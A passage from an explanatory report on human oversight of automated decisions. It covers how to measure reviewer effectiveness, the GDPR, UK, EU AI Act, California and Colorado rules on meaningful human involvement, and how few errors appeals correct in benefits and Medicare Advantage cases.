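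Adding a second person can also make both less careful. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) applied their human oversight framework to a hiring process with two official overseers and found a risk that neither would take full responsibility.

### Why an override rate misleads

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, but organisations can much more easily count how often reviewers disagree with the system. According to the EDPS report, an outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed it in 95% of cases. That figure alone is weak evidence of whether the police were careful.

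Suppose two agencies each review 10,000 findings and override 2% of them.

| | Careful review of a good system | Neglect of a bad system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong findings | 150 | 1,000 |
| Errors caught | 135 | 150 |
| False overturns | 65 | 50 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Catch rate | 90% | 15% |
| Escaped errors | 15 | 850 |

Setting an override target would not help. If managers at the agency with the good system demanded a rate of 5%, reviewers would have to overturn at least 350 correct findings to reach it.

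Telling the two agencies apart requires both the catch rate and the false-overturn rate, and measuring either one requires someone to establish the right answers. An experienced auditor can do this by investigating a random sample of reviewed findings from scratch, without seeing what the reviewer decided. The sample must include approvals as well as overrides, because missed errors are among the approvals. The checklist gives 10% of decision logs as an example sample size. But even 1,000 of the benefits agency's reviewed findings would contain only about 40 wrong ones. If caseworkers had caught 60% of those, the true catch rate could plausibly be from about 45% to 75%.

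Review time is easier to measure. The average can hide a problem, so the agency should look at the spread of times and at whether caseworkers opened the payslips. Someone who approves most findings within 30 seconds has almost certainly not checked them. A long review is weaker evidence of care, since the caseworker may have left the file open while doing something else.

Agreement between reviewers shows whether they apply the same standard. But two caseworkers who each override 2% of findings at random will agree 96% of the time, because they both approve nearly everything. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this:

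kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If the two caseworkers agree on 97% of findings, kappa is only about 0.23, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Even if kappa is high, both caseworkers may be making the same mistakes.

### Seeded cases and practice without AI

A seeded case is a case with a known error that an organisation places among real cases. Security staff who screen X-ray images use a version called Threat Image Projection. The software inserts a fictional weapon or other threat into an image at unpredictable times, then tells the operator at once whether they found or missed it. The EDPS report recommends the technique because people become less vigilant when real failures are rare, and because the feedback gives them practice.

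Seeding also produces many more known errors than a random sample. With 100 seeded findings, the benefits agency could measure a 60% catch rate to within about 10 percentage points. It would need a safeguard to remove every seeded finding, including those that caseworkers approved, before a letter went out.

Seeded cases can make reviewers look better than they are, because an organisation can plant only the errors it has thought of. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched scans for lung nodules. The researchers had inserted a gorilla, 48 times larger than the average nodule, into the last scan. About 83% of the radiologists missed it, which a test using only nodules would not have revealed.

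The measured catch rate also depends on the mix of seeded errors. Suppose again that caseworkers catch 90% of late-wage errors but only 10% of name mix-ups. If late wages make up 80% of the seeded errors, the measured catch rate will be 74%. If the two kinds are equally common among real errors, the true rate is 50%.

Reviewers may also check more carefully during a test because they know about it, or because seeding makes errors more common than usual. The agency can reduce this gap between test and normal performance by copying real errors found through audits and appeals, in their real proportions, and by comparing the results with those of its random audits. These steps won't cover kinds of error that nobody has discovered yet.

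The checklist also recommends testing staff periodically without the system. Gaube and colleagues warn that people who rely on AI can lose the expertise they need to oversee it. These tests also give a baseline. If caseworkers spot 80% of late wage payments on their own but only 60% when they see the system's finding, showing it is probably making them worse. Buçinca and colleagues included a group with no AI, so they could see that forcing had only partly solved the problem.

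### Should agencies have to prove that oversight works?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies from around the world. He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect, and thinks governments have relied on human oversight without finding out whether it works. Agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than staff do, then ask the same staff to catch the algorithms' mistakes.

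He also argues that ineffective oversight itself causes harm. Promising that a person will check each output makes a flawed system seem safe enough to use. It also shifts blame from the leaders who chose the system to the employee who used it. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent man, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, even though by his own account the system was wrong 96% of the time.

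If officials trust an algorithm only because staff will often override it, Green says, they should improve it or stop using it. He would make agencies justify a system before adopting it, in two stages:

1. The agency explains in writing why the algorithm suits the decision. Some uses, such as police facial recognition, would be off limits however accurate the system was. For others, the agency must show that the algorithm is accurate, fair and open to inspection, and that the decision doesn't depend too heavily on individual judgement. If people will oversee it, the agency must test whether they can, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would use it. It must also plan to monitor them after launch.
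2. The agency publishes this report, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve the system. Green's model is a 2018 law in Cambridge, Massachusetts, under which city departments need the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

The best reply to Green is that some faults appear only after launch. Allegheny County's tool would probably have passed a test on past data, because the problem lay in its live database queries. Hotline workers corrected for many of the wrong scores before anyone had diagnosed the problem. Green mentions the Allegheny study but gives more weight to evidence that experts follow wrong advice. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that much of the research on oversight consists of controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. Such studies may underrate staff who can open the records and make phone calls.

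This is also a problem for his proposal, because the tests he wants before launch would be similar experiments. Gaube and colleagues doubt that standard evaluation methods can fully capture how oversight works inside an organisation. An agency that had to prove everything in advance might reject a useful system or approve a system based on an unrealistic test. The benefits agency could instead start with a few thousand findings, delay all deductions so that it could reverse mistakes, and expand only if audits and seeded cases showed an adequate catch rate.

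That is a good reason to keep reviewers and to test them in real work, but it does not justify using them to excuse a system already known to be bad, as happened in Detroit. The EDPS checklist matches Green's view that an organisation should fix a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm before putting it into use.

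## What the law counts as human involvement

The benefits agency can use audits and seeded cases to measure how many errors its caseworkers catch, but the catch rate matters little in law. The test in most laws on automated decisions is whether a person really took part. The strictest rules usually cover only decisions that software makes alone, so an employer that can show a manager was involved may avoid a ban or a duty to explain itself to the people it rejects. This gives organisations a reason to overstate human involvement.

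### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. An organisation can make such a decision only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents.

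Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, an organisation can't escape the article by inventing human involvement, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The authorities rejected a literal reading, under which a clerk clicking "confirm" would be enough to exempt a decision from the article.

The EU Court of Justice extended the article's reach in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The company calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. After a lender refused someone a loan because of a poor score, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it made no decisions, because the lenders chose whom to lend to.

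The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The judges were also concerned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could demand an explanation only from the lender, which didn't know how SCHUFA had built the score.

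Applicants may therefore have been subject to an automated decision even if a bank employee handled every application. A company that scores job applicants for employers could face the same argument. But the court did not say how heavily the decision-maker must rely on the score, and a lender that refused 70% of low-scoring applicants would be a harder case.

Regulators and courts have since applied Article 22 to similar practices. Austria's data protection authority ruled automated credit scores unlawful in September 2025. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before site visits, according to the marketing news site PPC Land.

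### The Uber fine

The most expensive Article 22 case so far began when 171 French Uber drivers took their complaints to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation. In 2020 the organisation complained on their behalf to the CNIL, France's data protection authority, and added to the complaint in 2021. The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the complaint had already led to fines of €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in 2024 for transferring data outside the EU. Uber is contesting both fines.

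The new decision concerns events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software monitored drivers' behavior and customer ratings. It temporarily blocked the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud, for example because they seemed to have taken detours to inflate fares or accepted trips they did not intend to complete. Low ratings could also lead to a temporary block and, if they persisted, to a permanent one, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Blocked drivers could not earn anything through Uber.

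The AP reasoned that blocking an account significantly affects a driver because it stops the driver's income. It found that no human intervened in these decisions, so they were solely automated and Article 22 prohibited them. "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being," said the AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier. The AP also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions.

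The AP fined Uber €824,990,000 in a decision dated 17 August 2026. Sterling reported for Reuters, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, that only Meta has received a larger fine under the GDPR. The legal maximum is 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, and Uber's was about €44.5 billion in 2025, so the AP could have fined it almost €1.8 billion.

Uber called the decision wrong and the fine disproportionate. It told Reuters that its policies include human review and let drivers dispute a suspension. It said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it did not make them permanent without human review. It also denied ever having automated permanent deactivation, which contradicts the AP's finding on low ratings. Uber added that few drivers were affected, since it had deactivated 126 in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure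 covers only one year and excludes drivers suspended for suspected fraud.

The European Data Protection Board reported in October that Uber had stopped the practices and appealed, and that no court had given a final ruling. The amount of the fine may well change. PPC Land reports that courts have annulled, or companies are challenging, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by May 2026. A Swiss digital-rights group, PersonalData.io, is preparing a class action to seek compensation for the drivers.

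If the AP is right about the facts, this is an easy case, because nobody looked at the decisions before they took effect. A later review would not help Uber much, since the driver had already lost income. But if the court accepts that staff reviewed the permanent deactivations, it will have to decide whether their review was good enough.

In a case brought by drivers whom Uber had accused of fraud, the company said that a team in Kraków had reviewed the evidence. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the team's role was little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications the reviewers had or that they had any real influence on the result.

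In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. A company could then decide by software alone even if a person could have made the same decision. PPC Land argues that the Uber case would have looked different under that text. For example, Uber might have argued that its contracts with drivers required quick suspensions, without having to explain why a person couldn't make those decisions.

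### The UK moves from a ban to safeguards

The UK has already relaxed its version of the rule. Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026, but only for decisions made from that date. An organisation may now let software make most kinds of significant decision, provided it gives people safeguards such as the right to contest the result. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

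A narrower ban remains for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. Software alone can make a decision based on such data only if the person explicitly consents, or if a contract or law requires or allows the decision and there is also a substantial public interest. An agency that used medical records to assess disability benefits would have to meet one of these conditions, but one that compared wages with payroll data usually would not.

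Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Under the ICO's draft guidance of March 2026, a human reviewer must assess the decision while they can still affect the outcome, and must have the discretion and authority to change it. They need enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks, and they must take account of the data behind the decision. The organisation should record the reviewer's part in the decision.

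The ICO lists these criteria as examples, not a complete test, but it wants reviewers to apply them to every decision about a person. It rejects occasional spot checks because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement. It also doesn't count merely entering the data as human involvement. If a bank's software sets a customer's credit limit and staff look at the case only when the customer complains, the decision is solely automated.

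One of the ICO's examples does count as human involvement, because a manager makes the decision. A clocking-in system reports that an employee has repeatedly been late, and a personnel manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning.

The guidance was still a draft in June. The law firm Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment the ICO is watching* says the final text is expected later in 2026, with a statutory code of practice to follow. The definition in Article 22A is already law, but employers can't yet treat the detailed criteria as settled.

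If the benefits agency's caseworkers review only the riskiest 20,000 findings, the other 80,000 are solely automated. The agency can audit a random 1,000 of them to estimate how often the system is wrong, but under the rule on spot checks this does not change the legal status of the rest. The agency can still use this arrangement if it gives the claimants in all 80,000 cases the safeguards. UK law therefore lets an organisation review only the cases where a check is worth its cost, while EU law would also require a legal ground for automating the others.

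Many employers seem not to know which of their decisions fall under the rule. In the ICO's recruitment research, most employers thought their tools only supported decisions, but employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on scores when there were many applicants. Managers often rejected low scorers at a glance, so the successful and rejected applicants for the same job may have had legally different kinds of decision.

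The ICO told employers either to involve a person meaningfully in the decision about every candidate or to provide the safeguards for automated decisions. In its example of acceptable involvement, a recruiter reviews all the scores, profiles and interview answers, can also consult the CVs, and then decides on each candidate. At five minutes each, reviewing 10,000 applicants would take more than 800 hours, so large employers will probably find the safeguards cheaper.

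### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act covers high-risk systems, whether or not the decision is solely automated. These include many systems that organisations use for hiring, credit, public benefits, policing and border control. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes.

The main duty falls on the provider, usually the company that develops the system. It must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, and interpret, disregard or reverse its output. Where appropriate, they must also be able to stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

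Article 14 generally does not require a person to check each decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as using cameras to find a particular face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The amendments of 2025–26 moved the start to 2 December 2027 for systems in areas such as hiring, credit and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for systems that form part of regulated products such as medical devices.

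Unusually, Article 14 names automation bias. The provider must enable overseers to remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system. Awareness may not be enough, since warning professionals about bias made little difference in the European Commission's own hiring and lending experiment. Article 14 does not set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

Complying with the AI Act doesn't satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR. A lender could buy a well-designed scoring system, train an employee to monitor it and still make every loan decision automatically. It would then need one of the GDPR's grounds for doing so.

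### California's privacy rules and SB 947

In California, human involvement can exempt a system from the privacy rules. New regulations that take effect on 1 January 2027 cover automated decision-making technology only if it replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that this means a business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Involvement counts only if the person understands what the output means, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the power to reach a different decision.

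The test resembles the UK's, but a business gains more by passing it, because it doesn't have to give people the notice about the technology that the regulations otherwise require or let them opt out of it. Many organisations are exempt whether or not they pass, because the rules apply only to businesses that have more than about $28 million in annual revenue, hold data on at least 100,000 people or households, or get most of their revenue from selling or sharing personal data.

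California's Senate Bill 947 covers fewer decisions but sets a stricter requirement. Before an employer disciplines or dismisses a worker based on an automated system's output, someone must independently verify that output. The bill's start date is July 2027.

How much this protects workers depends on what counts as independent. Suppose a software dashboard shows that a warehouse worker has missed her targets for three weeks. A manager who only looks at the dashboard again confirms what the software reported, not whether it is right. If the manager asks the worker, he or she may learn that her scanner was broken, and can check this in the repair log. A rule requiring information from outside the tool, which Allegheny County's hotline workers had, would protect workers better than a second reading of the same score.

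### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 has no general exemption for decisions that a person reviews, as the law firm ZwillGen points out. It applies whenever an output "materially influences" a serious decision, meaning the output was more than a trivial factor and affected the result. The law requires the Attorney General to adopt rules on parts of it by 1 January 2027, the day it takes effect, and also allows the Attorney General to clarify this definition.

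Influence is hard to prove from outside. A rejected applicant doesn't know whether the recruiter saw her score or cared about it. The rules therefore start from a presumption. In the draft that accompanied the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) in August, the state would presume that a score, ranking or recommendation had materially influenced a decision if three things were true:

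- It concerned the person affected.
- The decision-maker had reviewed it, or someone had used it to screen what the decision-maker saw.
- It was consistent with the outcome.

Hiring the top candidates from a ranking the recruiter has seen would trigger the presumption, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*.

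The department offered two versions of what an organisation would have to show in reply. Under the stricter version, an output was exempt only if its effect was trivial or incidental. An employer could prove this by showing, for example, that the recruiter had recorded her own judgement before the score was available, or had never seen the score.

Under the looser version, an output could count as minor if other information played a "significantly larger role". The employer could show that the recruiter had independently examined substantial other information that supported the outcome, and that she had the authority and knowledge to decide. According to the privacy law blog Byte Back (2026), companies could more easily escape the law this way, given how they work today.

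The looser version is also harder to verify. A time stamp showing that a judgement was recorded before the score appeared is good evidence that the score didn't shape it. But a recruiter who saw the score first can believe that the CV persuaded her even if the score affected how she read it, much as the AI's estimates swayed the pathology experts.

By October the department had chosen the looser version, according to Crenshaw's (2026) *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce. Crenshaw still objected to the presumption because a trained reviewer who independently reaches the same conclusion as the software would trigger it. He argued that this confuses correlation with causation and gives companies less reason to pay for human review.

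Agreement doesn't prove influence, but the presumption only decides who must produce the evidence. The employer has the logs, the notes and the recruiter, while the applicant has only a rejection letter. The objection about incentives is also weaker than it looks, because real review produces the evidence needed to rebut the presumption.

The Attorney General adopted the final rules on 19 November. According to Staney's *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (2026), the presumption in these rules applies to a score or ranking that the organisation reviewed "before or during the decision-making process". To rebut it, an employer needs evidence of what else the recruiter looked at, how much time she had and whether she had the authority to disagree. Staney doubts that many hiring teams have written any of this down.

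An organisation that can't rebut the presumption can still lawfully use the score, but it must give people notice and, after an adverse decision, an explanation and the chance to ask for reconsideration. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) also required the explanation to describe accurately what part the software and any human reviewers had played. In one sample letter, a worker learns that two human reviewers checked the decision not to promote her. That would be useful to know, but she still couldn't tell from it whether they had read her file.

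A violation is a deceptive trade practice, which the Attorney General can pursue. Crenshaw reports that the department promised in October to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adjust. An employer with sloppy records may therefore face little pressure at first.

### The regimes compared

Human involvement has different legal effects in these regimes. It takes a decision outside the GDPR's ban, the UK's safeguards and California's privacy rules. The AI Act and SB 947 require it. In Colorado, an organisation can use it as evidence that the law does not apply.

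| | What triggers the rule | When a person must act | What the person must do | Who must prove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | A solely automated decision with a serious effect | Before the decision takes effect | Consider the relevant data, with authority to change the result | The organisation |
| UK Article 22A | The same | Before it takes effect, in every case | Assess the decision and the data behind it, with training and authority | The organisation, from its records |
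| AI Act Article 14 | A high-risk system | While the system is in use | Monitor it, and be able to override or stop it | The provider for the design, the user for its staff |
| California privacy rules | Software that replaces human decision-making | Before the business decides | Analyse the output and other relevant information | No presumption either way |
| California SB 947 | Discipline or dismissal based on an automated output | Before the employer acts | Verify the output independently | The employer, which must have the check done |
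| Colorado SB 26-189 | An output that materially influences a serious decision | No review required beforehand | To rebut the presumption, examine substantial other information | The organisation, once someone has reviewed the score |

The same process can therefore have a different legal status in each place. Suppose a recruiter spends ten minutes on every application, reads the CV and the software's score together, and usually agrees with the score. In the UK and under California's privacy rules, she has probably made the decision herself. In Colorado, the state presumes that the score influenced her, and her employer has to show that the CV mattered much more than the score.

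Who bears the burden of proof may matter more than how the tests are worded. The UK's criteria are detailed, but an applicant can't see whether a manager met them. The ICO learned about the cursory checks on low scorers only because employers agreed to describe their processes. In Colorado, an employer without records loses a dispute over whether human involvement was sufficient.

### Whether a nominal sign-off would pass

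If the benefits agency cut each review from 20 minutes to 30 seconds, a year's reviews would cost £37,500 instead of £1.5 million. The agency could still train its caseworkers, give them written authority to override findings, and put a link to the payslips on every screen. A competent person would formally approve each finding, but would not have time to open the payslips.

A regulator who examined this process closely should reject it under the GDPR and the UK rules, because the caseworkers have no time to consider the data. The AP's draft guidance of March 2025 requires reviewers to have the power to overrule the software and to use that power when the case warrants it. A business running the same process in California would fail the privacy test, which requires someone to analyse the output.

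But someone has to investigate first. The Uber fine came six years after the French complaint, in a case where the AP found no human involvement at all. A nominal review is harder to detect because it has a named reviewer and a record of her approval. The claimant can't tell from her letter whether the caseworker spent 20 minutes or 30 seconds on the decision.

The UK's change in the law has weakened the motive to pretend that a human was involved in a decision. When the law banned most automated decisions, an organisation that admitted to making them might have had to stop. Now it can usually continue if it provides the required safeguards. These also cost money, but an agency that already handles appeals has many of them in place. The motive remains strong where the ban still applies, as with medical data, and in California, where a convincing claim of human involvement removes a business's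 duties under the privacy rules.

Colorado's presumption would apply to an employer that kept only a list of approvals. An employer determined to avoid it could make each recruiter tick a box that reads "I considered the full application". Computer logs are harder to fake. If they show that the recruiter rejected 60 people in half an hour without opening a CV, the ticked boxes become evidence against the employer. The Attorney General would still have to ask for the logs, which is less likely in routine cases given the stated focus on intentional violations.

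A second signature alone should not satisfy SB 947 if "independently" means that the manager must use evidence from outside the system. A quick sign-off might be enough if the word means only that a different person must look at the output.

An organisation might not need a person to sign off on each decision to comply with the AI Act. Outside biometric identification, one trained supervisor with the power to intervene could oversee thousands of automated decisions. The supervisor needs enough time and support, but the Act doesn't specify how many decisions one person can oversee.

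An honest review can satisfy these rules and still miss many errors. Even the most experienced radiologists missed many in the mammography experiment. If the benefits agency returned to 20-minute reviews and its caseworkers opened every payslip, their work would very probably count as meaningful human involvement. They would still miss 1,600 wrong findings a year, and the people who received letters based on those findings would have to appeal.

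## Appeals after the decision

The shop worker could win an appeal by showing that her employer paid her February wages in March. But she has to get through several steps first, and most people in her position never start an appeal.

### The steps of an appeal

To appeal, a claimant first needs notice that the agency has made a decision and used software to make it. If she sees only a smaller payment in her bank account, she may blame a late transfer until the appeal deadline has passed.

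In WISeR, a US pilot, technology companies use AI to screen requests for certain treatments for patients on Medicare, the public health insurance for older and disabled Americans. In February 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, found that the Arizona contractor had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients, as Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. The contractor blamed technical problems and said its process met the programme's deadlines by the end of the month.

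The letter also has to give reasons specific enough to dispute. "Your earnings did not match our records" gives the shop worker nothing to check, but she can compare "your employer reported £1,600 for March and you reported £800" with her payslips. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment graduate student Kerry Thornhill filed on Colorado's draft rules, gives an example from hiring. An applicant who learns only that an employer considered "employment information" has nothing specific to investigate. If she learns that the employer counted four months of relevant experience and required twelve, she can question the count or how the employer applied the rule. Doctors in Washington state complained that WISeR's contractor there sent incomplete or blank letters.

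The claimant also needs a way to submit new evidence, such as the payslip and her manager's apology. If the reviewer can see only the original file, the second decision will probably repeat the first.

The reviewer should have had no part in the first decision. A caseworker who approved the finding has a reason to defend it, and a new reviewer who runs the case through the same software is hardly more independent. When an insurer in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the government's own Medicare insurance, denies care as medically unnecessary, a doctor who was not involved in the denial must reconsider it on appeal. If the insurer still refuses, the case goes automatically to an outside reviewer.

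The claimant needs enough time to collect her documents, and the agency needs a deadline for answering. Without a deadline, the agency can defeat an appeal by ignoring it. WISeR's contractors are supposed to answer treatment requests within 72 hours, but one request waited 83 days, according to records that the digital-rights group EFF obtained in a lawsuit. Delay does the most harm when people can't manage without what they have lost. The average stay in a skilled nursing facility, where patients recover after leaving hospital, cost Medicare $16,000 in 2023, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*. Few patients can pay that themselves and claim it back later.

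The agency has to answer the point she raised. If it writes only "We have reviewed your case and our decision is unchanged", she can't tell whether anyone opened the payslip, and she has little to take to a tribunal. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that people need reasons they can follow and a credible review of the decision, as well as accuracy, before they will accept an AI system's authority.

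### Rights to reasons and to a second look

When the GDPR allows a solely automated decision because a contract requires it or the person consents, Article 22(3) gives the person at least the right to obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems*, point out that if a law authorises the decision instead, the GDPR requires "suitable" safeguards without naming any. Many decisions by public agencies would be authorised this way. In 2021 Italy's data protection authority fined the food-delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million, partly for failing to give its riders the Article 22(3) safeguards.

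In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on what counts as an adequate explanation. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. An organisation might instead explain how far different personal data would have changed the outcome. If it claims the details are a trade secret, it must show them to a regulator or court, which weighs the secret against the person's right to an explanation.

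Under this approach, a benefits agency could tell the shop worker that it would have found no overpayment if her March earnings had been £800. That would point her to the doubled wages, but it wouldn't explain why the payroll record showed them in one month.

These GDPR rights don't apply once a human takes a meaningful part in the decision. Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap. A person seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output can ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if a human made it. But Article 86 doesn't entitle them to have the decision reconsidered.

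In the UK, Article 22C requires organisations that make significant, solely automated decisions to give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Section 50C of the *Data Protection Act 2018* requires the same safeguards from police and other law-enforcement bodies. These bodies can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but a person must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. Anyone judging whether that reconsideration was meaningful must consider how far it relied on profiling, which should count against a reviewer who only rereads the same risk score. Neither provision sets a deadline for answering an appeal or requires a new reviewer, although ministers can add requirements by regulation.

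Colorado's right to reconsideration covers more decisions, because it can apply even when a person took part in the decision. Its weakness is that it is limited to what is "commercially reasonable", so an employer that has rejected 9,900 applicants could argue that reconsidering them all would cost too much. In a comment, Thornhill asks the state to protect people from avoidable harm while a review is pending, and to require records of what the human decision-maker considered at the time.

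### Kaminski and Urban on the right to contest

Kaminski and Urban base their proposed right to contest AI on due process, the principle that people should be able to challenge a decision that takes something important from them. They would apply it to companies as well as governments.

Existing schemes for contesting a decision differ in two ways. A scheme can set exact rules about steps and deadlines, or a looser standard such as a fair opportunity to object. It can also provide only a procedure, or add a substantive right that defines when the person should win. The GDPR sets a loose standard and mostly concerns procedure, so each organisation largely decides what contesting a decision involves.

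US law on credit card billing is much more exact. A customer has 60 days to dispute a charge. The card company must acknowledge the complaint within 30 days and resolve it within two billing cycles, and it can't collect the disputed amount in the meantime. The law also defines the billing errors the company must correct.

Exact rules like these suit the benefits agency, which handles thousands of similar disputes about wages and dates. They would fit less well where the decision involves judgement, such as when an employer rates a candidate's interview. Critics usually object that individual rights favour people with the time and confidence to use them, so the agency would still need the system-wide rules that Kaminski and Urban also support.

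### How few errors appeals correct

The share of errors that appeals correct is

share corrected = appeal rate among people with wrong decisions × their success rate

After routed review, 2,320 wrong findings remain at the benefits agency. If 10% of the affected claimants appeal and 80% of them win, the agency corrects 186 findings, or 8%, and the other 2,134 people keep paying money they don't owe.

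Better hearings can't raise the number of corrected findings much. If every deserving appeal succeeded, the agency would still correct only 232 findings. Doubling the appeal rate to 20% would correct 371, so the agency would probably do better to spend its money on clearer letters and a simpler appeal form than on hearings.

Appeals could replace the checkpoint only if far more people used them. The agency's reviewers caught 1,680 of the original 4,000 wrong findings. At an 80% success rate, more than half of the 4,000 claimants would have to appeal for appeals to correct as many.

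Appeals also correct errors in only one direction, because claimants don't complain when the system misses an overpayment or a caseworker wrongly drops a correct finding. An agency that learned about its mistakes only from appeals would not find out when it had been too lenient.

### Denials in US health insurance

Medicare Advantage insurers have to report how many requests for prior authorisation (approval before treatment) they deny and what happens on appeal. Their figures don't separate decisions that involved AI from those that didn't. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) gives the latest figures, for 2024.

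Insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests, or 7.7%. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of these denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those appealed. Appeals therefore changed about 380,000 of the 4.1 million denials, or 9.3%.

Individual companies' rates vary widely around the averages. UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of requests and Elevance 4.2%. Members appealed almost 20% of denials at CVS Health but only 1.6% at Kaiser, which mostly runs its own hospitals. Centene reversed 95.5% of the denials that its members appealed.

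Appeal results also depend on the kind of care. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), examined requests that 19 insurers handled in June 2024. Patients appealed 18% of denials for skilled nursing facilities, and insurers reversed 95% of those appealed. The reversal rate was 43% for inpatient rehabilitation, according to the American Hospital Association (AHA), and 36% for long-term care hospitals, according to HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*.

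### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

People tend to appeal the denials they expect to overturn, so an 80.7% reversal rate on appeal does not mean that about four in five of all denials were wrong. Nobody has re-examined the 88.5% of denials that were not appealed. Even if every reversal corrected a mistake, the overall error rate could be anywhere from 9.3%, if all the unappealed denials were right, to 97.8%, if all of them were wrong.

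At the benefits agency, the reversal rate could vary widely without any change in the number of wrong findings. About 95,800 correct findings stand after routed review. Suppose nobody wins an appeal against a correct finding:

| | 1 in 2,000 people with correct findings appeals | 1 in 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals against wrong findings | 232 | 232 |
| Appeals against correct findings | 48 | 958 |
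| Successful appeals | 186 | 186 |
| Reversal rate | 66% | 16% |

In both cases only 2.4% of the findings that stood were wrong.

A random sample avoids this problem. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) used a sample of 250 denials that 15 large insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. Coding experts reviewed the denials, and doctors examined the medical records in some of them. The inspector general estimated that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. In the same year, Medicare Advantage insurers reversed more than 80% of the denials that people appealed.

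These two figures also give a rough idea of how many wrong denials were corrected on appeal. People appealed 7.5% of denials in 2019, so insurers reversed about 6 in every 100 denials. If all 6 were among the 13 wrong ones, appeals corrected almost half of the errors, far more than the 8% at the benefits agency. The true share was probably lower, because some reversals happen when a doctor sends a document that was missing from the first request, which KFF gives as a possible explanation for the high reversal rate. A missing document didn't always justify the denial, though, since the inspector general found that insurers sometimes asked for more documents when the file already contained enough evidence.

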